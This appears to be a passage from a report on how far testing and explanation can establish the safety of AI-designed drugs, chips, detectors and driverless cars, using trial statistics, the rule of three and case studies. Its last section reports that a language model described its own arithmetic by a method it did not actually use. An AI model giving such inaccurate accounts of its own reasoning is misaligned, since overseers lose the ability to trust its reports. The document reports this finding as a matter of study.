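The model does not prove this hypothesis. People rarely measure how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients, partly because only the drugs that pass the test reach patients. Norstella points to other explanations, such as harder diseases and more crowded markets. The narrower conclusion is better supported, because it follows from the arithmetic and because Scannell and Bosley got similar results for many distributions other than the bell curve.

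Capable AI makes the issue more pressing, because it can increase the number of candidates enormously without improving the tests.

### How have AI-discovered drugs done?

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They examined companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40 per cent. The samples were small. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 drugs had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2.

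With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anything from 12 to 74 per cent. That range includes both Norstella's 28 per cent and the 48.6 per cent from Wong and colleagues' data, so the result cannot show whether AI helped, hurt or made no difference.

The Phase 1 result is harder to explain by chance. If the true pass rate were the 66 per cent that Wong and colleagues found for the whole industry, the chance of at least 21 of 24 drugs passing would be only about 2 per cent. There are still two quite different ways to explain the result.

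*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which is what Phase 1 tests. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether blocking the target helps patients, and AI has not yet made that less uncertain. The other explanation is that the companies chose easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes used familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

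A newer comparison by the data company IQVIA partly addresses this by comparing programmes that used AI at small drug companies with programmes that did not at similar companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says that 75 per cent of the AI programmes passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for the others, while Phase 2 rates were about the same. Phase 3 had too few results to analyse.

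Roland reasonably argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs into trials faster, those drugs would fail more often in Phase 2, and they did not. Because AI drugs did better in Phase 1 and equally well in Phase 2, a larger share of them got through both. But IQVIA matched the companies by size, not by how well scientists already understood the drugs' targets, and the largest group of AI programmes designed molecules, typically for known targets. A comparison with ordinary drugs for the same targets would be more convincing. The group of verified AI programmes was also still small.

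### The missing link between binding and benefit

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, 2026), by a team that Bender led, is more sceptical. A co-author summarises its argument in Shaywitz (2026), *AI in Drug R&D*. The team calls the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". It modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages, and found that better success in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, would help most. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, because that is where the data are.

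Databases contain more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug must bind its target, reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe enough to take, and help the patient. The AI-designed proteins that bound in laboratory tests have passed only the first of these checks.

The team's supplement gives a simple example of how a predictor can learn a misleading correlation. Researchers looked for chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds from others, and the highest-ranked features were pieces of sugar rings. Many compounds from plants and other living things are bitter, and many of them also contain sugars, so the two often occur together in the data. A chemist would immediately see that sugar is a strange explanation for bitterness, but similar coincidences in other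 datasets are much harder to spot.

Scannell is also a co-author of the 2026 paper, so its emphasis on predictive validity is not independent support for his earlier model. But Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, also supports the argument. She worries that AI makes better molecules for targets that may be wrong. According to Shaywitz, she points out that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

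Koller also explains that progress has been uneven because AI improves quickly when it gets fast, cheap and accurate feedback, such as a compiler gives a programmer. The most important feedback in medicine comes from patients, and when a disease progresses slowly, more computing power can't speed up that feedback.

The sceptics' evidence comes from drugs that finished Phase 2 by 2023. Those drugs came from the AI tools of several years earlier, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the drugs' record is poor evidence of how well new AI systems choose targets. It is still good evidence about cell and animal tests, and a better AI system that learns from the same tests will inherit some of their errors.

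### Individual drugs

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In June 2026 it beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on Takeda's application by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

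People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus discovered it using both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for the label. This makes the success rate of "AI-discovered drugs" hard to measure, because a rate that includes borderline successes but leaves out borderline failures will be too high. Sotyktu had already shown that blocking zasocitinib's target, the protein TYK2, helps people with psoriasis. Approval of zasocitinib would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not that they can find a new target.

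Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick rentosertib's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, patients tolerated it well and the benefit grew with the dose, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That pattern is more convincing than a difference between two groups because chance would not usually produce it, but 71 patients is a small number to divide among several doses. Insilico dosed the first patient in a 52-week Phase 3 trial in September 2026. If about half of the drugs that reach Phase 3 are approved, rentosertib's chances are roughly even, or a little lower because its Phase 2a trial was small.

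Other AI candidates have already failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early-stage trial. Recursion, another leading company, had disappointing results with its main drug, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, and cut back its programmes. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well. Exscientia's own drug had not failed a trial, but the competitor had in effect tested the same hypothesis.

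Recursion has a more promising drug for a condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel. AI suggested this use for an existing drug, which Recursion licensed from Takeda. According to the PharmaVoice version of Bilodeau's article, the median patient's growths shrank by 43 per cent over three months in an early trial. The trial is due to finish in 2027.

Primack and Rychlewski (2026) point out in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but few of their medicines have got beyond Phase 2. They also mention one late-stage project of a different kind, in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose which features of each cancer patient's tumour a treatment should target. The companies have announced that a Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning. Every patient gets a different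 set of targets, so no trial can check each set in advance. The trial checks the method that chooses them, and a doctor treating a new patient has to rely on how well that method worked for earlier ones.

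## Can testing rule out rare or delayed harm?

Drug trials are usually much better at measuring benefits than harms. Suppose an arthritis pill relieves pain in 60 per cent of patients and a placebo does so in 40 per cent. A trial with 100 patients in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, because every patient provides evidence about pain. If the pill also causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody in the trial will develop it.

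A weak trial can also lead a company to drop a good drug because the trial missed its benefit, or to go ahead with a harmful drug that looks safe because the trial missed the harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* people in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians then look for the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

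*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3. If *n* people use something and none comes to harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is therefore about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*.

If no one in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. A drug with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the trial without a case. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

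| True rate of harm | Chance that a trial of 3,000 people has no cases | Cases among a million later users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 people without a single case.

The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise a case caused by the drug. Sudden liver failure is so unusual that one patient would raise suspicion. Heart attacks also happen without the drug, so doctors can detect extra ones only by comparing people who take it with people who don't. If 1 per cent of people would have a heart attack during the trial and the drug raises this to 1.1 per cent, the trial needs about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

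### When the acceptable failure rate is tiny

Critical equipment on airliners must average less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

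Nobody can demonstrate by testing that a system fails less than once per billion hours, because the rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

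Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times as long as it could be expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

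Another idea is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and to use the output that most versions agree on. Like other backups, this gives full protection only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. Seeing no joint failures in testing proves little, because, as Butler and Finelli point out, a joint failure that happens once in ten million hours would probably not appear in 100 years of testing.

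Testing can demonstrate very low failure rates when a system handles few inputs and a computer can run each one quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Computers have become much faster since Butler and Finelli wrote, so engineers can simulate far more running time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

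### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

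Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, which greatly increases the test distance needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that its cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same 100 cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for the 11 billion-mile figure, since about 99 people would die over that distance, but it matters more for cars that are much safer than human drivers. An exact calculation shows that if driverless cars cut deaths by 80 per cent, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to demonstrate that they are safer than human drivers.

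The newest large record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. That works out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the long-run average over that distance could be as high as nine, still a reduction of about 85 per cent.

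An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the same city streets. Some narrower claims are still out of reach:

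- **Deaths.** Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Even with no deaths at all, 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.
- **Single cities.** Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about two serious crashes. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had a clean record about 15 per cent of the time.
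- **Other roads.** The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- **The current software.** The total combines many software versions, and any one of them has driven only part of the distance.
- **Careful drivers.** The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

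Waymo also collected these miles by carrying passengers, so it could not have used the record to decide whether to start. It relied on a safety case for that decision.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a system before they test it in use, and a short test without failures adds little to that trust. A system that fails once in a million hours will survive a 1,000-hour test 99.9 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 hours will survive it 90 per cent of the time. By the odds rule, passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that the system is the more reliable one by only 1.1. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident after such a short test that the system fails only once in a million hours must already have believed it.

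Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to combine a prior belief about a self-driving car's safety with its road record. The belief could come from simulations, or from checking a simple safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong. The assessor has to state only one thing, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car kills fewer than one person per 10 billion miles. The method then makes the least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent. If the road record is clean, it assumes that a bad car is only slightly worse than a human driver, which makes it very hard to tell from a good one.

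Under these assumptions, the car must drive about 69 million clean miles before the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This figure is lower than Kalra and Paddock's entirely because of the assessor's starting belief. If the assessor starts with 50 per cent confidence instead, the car needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as their figure (although their 95 per cent is a different kind of confidence).

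An assessor could justify the 90 per cent by pointing to similar systems that passed the same checks and turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a method has worked in all *n* previous uses, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent.

But people can count those eight systems as successes only if they know each met the same tiny failure rate. They can learn this from very long use, but the argument is circular if they believe it because of the method's good reputation.

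If a new airliner differs only slightly from an old one, the old one's long service record can provide evidence that the new one is safe before it enters service. Such records help much less with a really new design. Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and an AI-designed artifact may be unlike anything people have used before.

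### When conditions change

A test record can also lose value when the system moves somewhere new. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle. The assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence in the vehicle and sees it handle 200 situations in the new setting without a failure. With no earlier record, confidence rises to 84.4 per cent. If the vehicle had also handled 1,000 situations in the old setting without a failure, confidence rises to about 89.9 per cent. Confidence levels off as the old record grows further, because the remaining doubt is partly about whether the old setting is a good guide to the new one.

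Patients who take a drug after approval are often older and sicker than those in its trials, and many take it for much longer.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, and the data did not show a higher risk of heart attack or stroke.

In 2000, Merck published a trial that followed about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis for about nine months. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 per cent of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them.

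A later trial gave 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. A study led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

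Rofecoxib caused about seven extra clotting events per 1,000 people each year, which is not especially rare. The early trials had enough patients to reveal a harm that frequent if it had been an unusual kind of event. But clotting events are common even without the drug, and many painkiller trials are short. In a three-month trial with 1,000 people in each group, we would expect about four events on the drug and two on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

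The original report of the later rofecoxib trial put the start of the extra risk at about 18 months. Critics disputed this, and the journal corrected the article, so rofecoxib's harm may not have been delayed. If a harm takes five years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it, even with a million participants.

### Limits that don't depend on sampling

People can sometimes limit harm without waiting to see how often it happens. A 50-kilogram delivery robot moving at walking pace has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190,000. Whatever mistakes its software makes, the robot can't hit anyone harder than its weight and top speed allow. Engineers still have to check that the limit holds, for example when the robot rolls down a hill.

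Engineers also build in margins, such as designing a bridge to hold twice its expected load. This works because a structure that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable property. A program can handle a million ordinary requests and then fail on one odd input.

The other approach is to cap the number of people exposed. If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of harm, the rule of three limits the rate of harm to about 1 in 1,000. If the company then gives the drug to 2,000 people, it should expect at most about two cases. If it gives the drug to 10 million people, the same limit allows up to about 10,000 cases.

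*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to aircraft. A successful type may make tens of millions of flights, but perhaps only about 1,000 test flights before certification. To certify it, regulators need confidence only in the safety of the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence that a larger fleet will be safe for the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for driverless cars.

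Small steps let people stop after the first failure, before many more are exposed, but they don't make a failure less likely. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, if people begin with no idea how reliable a system is and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another 100 without failing is 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent. The chance that it reaches a million hours without failing is 0.1 per cent, however many steps people take.

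Expanding use in stages does not protect people if the first failure is a catastrophe, such as the release of a dangerous virus. It also fails if the harm is slow. If a drug takes five years to cause damage and the company expands its use every six months, the company will have expanded its use ten times by the time the first patient falls ill.

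## Is a design safer to trust when it comes with an explanation?

Suppose two AI-designed proteins stick to a virus equally well in the laboratory. Chemists know which parts of the first protein touch the virus and why they stick, but they know only the test result for the second. The second is an *opaque design*, one that people can test but cannot explain. The first has a *mechanistic rationale*, an account of why a design should work that leads to further testable predictions. For example, if the chemists are right about which parts touch the virus, changing one of them should stop the protein from sticking.

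An explanation that makes no further predictions is not a rationale in this sense. For example, "it binds because it has the right shape" could be said of any protein that binds.

### Designs that worked before anyone could explain them

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit could use 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip but had no clock, which engineers would normally use to time the tone. A computer generated 50 random circuits, loaded each one onto the real chip and measured its output. It then recombined and altered the better ones and tested those too. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other.

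To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held each cell's output constant, one at a time, and checked whether the circuit performed worse. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

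Engineers at Princeton design radio chips in a similar way. The chips contain small metal structures that pass signals between parts of a circuit, and designers normally choose these from textbook shapes. The Princeton group instead divides the space into a grid of tiles and uses a computer to choose which ones to fill with metal. The result looks like a QR code. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023) describe an amplifier with a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" structure that works from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range.

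The group has made and measured real chips, and Electronics For You reports that these matched and sometimes beat the work of experienced engineers. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. If such a chip performs differently after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why, according to Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*

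The third case exists only in simulation. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, bounce laser beams along arms four kilometres long to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better layouts. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 layouts that beat a planned successor to LIGO in simulation, even after they tuned that successor for the same task. At their peak, the best layouts were between two and five times as sensitive as the successor.

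Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not comprehend the AI's first designs. His team needed months to understand one of them. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector, probably to reduce quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried.

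Software from Krenn's group also found a simpler way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, which means linking them so that the outcome of measuring one is tied to the outcome of measuring the other. Krenn was at first convinced the design was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it did.

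### What an explanation adds

An explanation gives people more to test. Suppose a designer says that a molecule reduces inflammation by blocking a certain protein. If this is right, the molecule should not reduce inflammation in cells that lack the protein, and neither should a version of it that cannot bind to the protein. But a completely different molecule that blocks the same protein should reduce inflammation.

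Suppose each prediction is certain to come true if the rationale is right and has a 30 per cent chance of coming true if the rationale is wrong. By the odds rule, each success multiplies the odds that the rationale is right by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. If the three predictions are independent, three successes multiply the odds by about 37. The table starts with a rationale that has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

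| Predictions that came true | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the rationale is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 2 | 11 | 55% |
| 3 | 37 | 80% |

Even a correct rationale doesn't always give a correct prediction. If a correct rationale predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent of the time, three successes multiply the odds that the rationale is correct by 27. One failure divides those odds by seven, so two successes and a failure leave them about where they started.

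As with repeated laboratory tests, predictions that tend to succeed together provide less evidence than independent ones. The designer also has to state the predictions before seeing the results, since it is easy to adjust an explanation to fit them.

An explanation can also suggest where a design will fail. Thompson did not understand most of his circuit, but he knew it had no clock. It could measure time only by how fast its own components responded, and that speed changes with temperature. He therefore tested the circuit with a 60-watt bulb warming the chip, and again with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved and made errors outside it.

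He also guessed the circuit might depend on quirks of one patch of silicon, so he moved it to another part of the same chip, where it scored about 7 per cent worse. A further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. But he could not explain how the unconnected cells affected the output, so he could not list everything that might disturb them.

The detector designs show how an explanation can help people fix a design. Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the layouts by removing mirrors and spaces that made little difference. They realised only then that the heat-driven jitter of the mirrors would be unacceptably high in the layouts with very short light paths. A longer path lets the laser beam spread over more of each mirror, which averages out the jitter. So they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the layouts again.

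A design that comes with an explanation can still fail because of effects that the simulation omits. *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's laboratory, Caltech Experimental Gravity, lists several that Urania does not yet model, including the thermal motion of the wires that hold the mirrors. Some components would also have to meet their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1 per cent. Later work has made the search faster but has not added a physical test. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, then checked the network's best designs in the simulator.

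Finally, a rationale helps people judge whether a laboratory result will hold elsewhere. Suppose a drug helps mice by blocking a protein. If the same protein drives the disease in people, there is some reason to think the drug will help them too, and if the protein is not involved, there is good reason to stop. Without an explanation of how the drug works, researchers can only consider how similar mice and people are in general.

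Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, use a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand something if they can see roughly what follows from their theory without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's team once used its software to find a way to entangle particles that each have two possible states. Because the researchers could see why the method worked, they could extend it to particles with more states.

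### Drug targets with genetic support

These gains exist only if the rationale is right. Drug development offers a way to measure how much one kind of rationale helps. People born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. This suggested that a drug that blocked the PCSK9 protein would protect other people, and such drugs do.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. In about 7 per cent of them, human genetic data linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Pairings with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to an approved drug as pairings without it. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause, so researchers are usually sure which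 gene is responsible.

The benefit was largest in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in Phase 1. We would expect this pattern if genetics helps companies choose the right target.

Most drugs with genetic support still fail. Norstella's average success rate from Phase 1 to approval is 6.7 per cent, which would split into about 16 per cent for drugs with genetic support and about 6 per cent for drugs without it.

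Even fewer genes linked to a disease lead to a drug. In Minikel and colleagues' example of type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of approved drugs. Large genetic surveys of the population have linked 862 genes to the disease, but only three of them are targets of approved drugs and lack Mendelian evidence.

The main weakness of the 2.6 figure is that researchers found most of the genetic links after companies had started developing the drugs. A variant often lies near several genes, and a geneticist choosing between them may lean towards a known drug target, which would inflate the figure. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes that it is unclear how much a company would benefit from using genetic support to choose targets in advance.

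King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly answer this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that Mendelian evidence did. According to *ct-validation*, which describes an open software package for repeating the calculation, other teams have had trouble checking the 2.6 figure because it depends on proprietary data.

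Genetic support is also much stronger than most rationales, because it includes measurements of people. Someone born with a faulty gene has in effect taken a lifelong dose of a drug that blocks the gene's protein. A plausible account of how a protein causes disease might not improve a drug's chances nearly as much without such measurements.

### A drug that did what the theory asked

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many expected that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, so they prescribed drugs that did this.

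The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. The researchers first gave each patient a drug, and only patients whose extra beats it suppressed went on to the main part of the trial, where they received either the drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

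The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, and the most likely explanation is that this can set off fatal rhythms in damaged heart muscle. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of damage rather than the cause of death.

Good tests had supported two steps of the rationale, that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. Both findings would have been true whether or not suppressing the beats saved lives, so their likelihood ratio on that question was about 1.

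### Can accuracy matter more than explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies people's moods. London was responding to some ethicists who had argued that doctors should not rely on an AI system that cannot give reasons for its recommendations, even if it is more accurate than one that can.

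London then argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense may be no safer than one that doesn't. He concludes that people should care more about whether someone has carefully checked a system's accuracy for the particular job it will do. CAST supports him, since the theory was persuasive and only the trial revealed the harm.

A well-known case suggests the opposite. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network that nobody could interpret. A less accurate program used readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

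In hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network trained on these records had probably learned the same pattern. If hospitals had used it to decide whom to send home, some of the patients who most needed intensive care might not have got it, so the researchers decided the network was too risky to use.

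London's defenders can reply that the researchers had checked only how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, and that the right test would have been a trial in which the network decided who stayed in hospital. They are right, but patients in such a trial might have died, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

London's argument is strongest when the outcome is quick and common. Someone who takes aspirin for a headache learns within an hour or so whether it worked, and millions of people have done this. The argument is weaker for rare or delayed harms, because trials can easily miss them and an explanation may be the only early warning. If a chemical damages DNA in a laboratory dish, for example, that is a reason to worry about cancers that might take decades to appear.

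An explanation of how a design works can also miss its harms. Researchers had known for about a decade how aspirin relieves pain before they linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children.

### Explanations written by AI

Krenn's team sometimes needed weeks or months to explain one machine-made design. Language models can now write an explanation in minutes, but Kamitani and Shirakawa's work on convincing results suggests that an explanation can read well and still be false. This is a problem even if nobody has deliberately hidden a flaw in the design.

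Zhou and Sengupta tested how well an AI model can explain designs by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the tile layouts of 22 radio structures as text. They asked it to describe each structure as an ordinary circuit and predict how it would respond to signals, without using a calculator or a simulator. The explanations took a median of 16 minutes and cost about $2 each.

The model correctly traced how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated tile. Its predictions had roughly the right shape but put features at frequencies that were too low, typically by about 16 per cent in the machine-designed layouts. When it estimated the intended frequency of eight of those layouts, it was close for all three 80-gigahertz designs but wrong for all five 40-gigahertz ones, which it placed between 55 and 90 gigahertz.

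Most of the error came from the circuit the model described, not from its arithmetic, so an engineer who only checked that the predictions followed from the explanation would have found little wrong. For another layout, the model predicted two frequencies at which the signal would nearly vanish, but the simulation showed only one. The extra frequency also appears in textbook theory, which treats the metal paths as ideal and ignores the effect of their bends.

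The explanations were still useful. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications and let it change up to 12 tiles in each, with five simulations to check its work. All seven improved and five met their specifications, though only two had done so after the first edit, before the model had seen how any of its changes performed. The researchers did not compare this with an automatic search given the same number of simulations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. They ran each repair once, and nobody built the repaired structures.

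An AI system's account of its own reasoning can also describe a valid method that the system did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

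For someone checking a design, an accurate explanation of the design matters more than an accurate account of how the AI found it. A chemist can test a claim about which part of a protein touches a virus without knowing where the claim came from.

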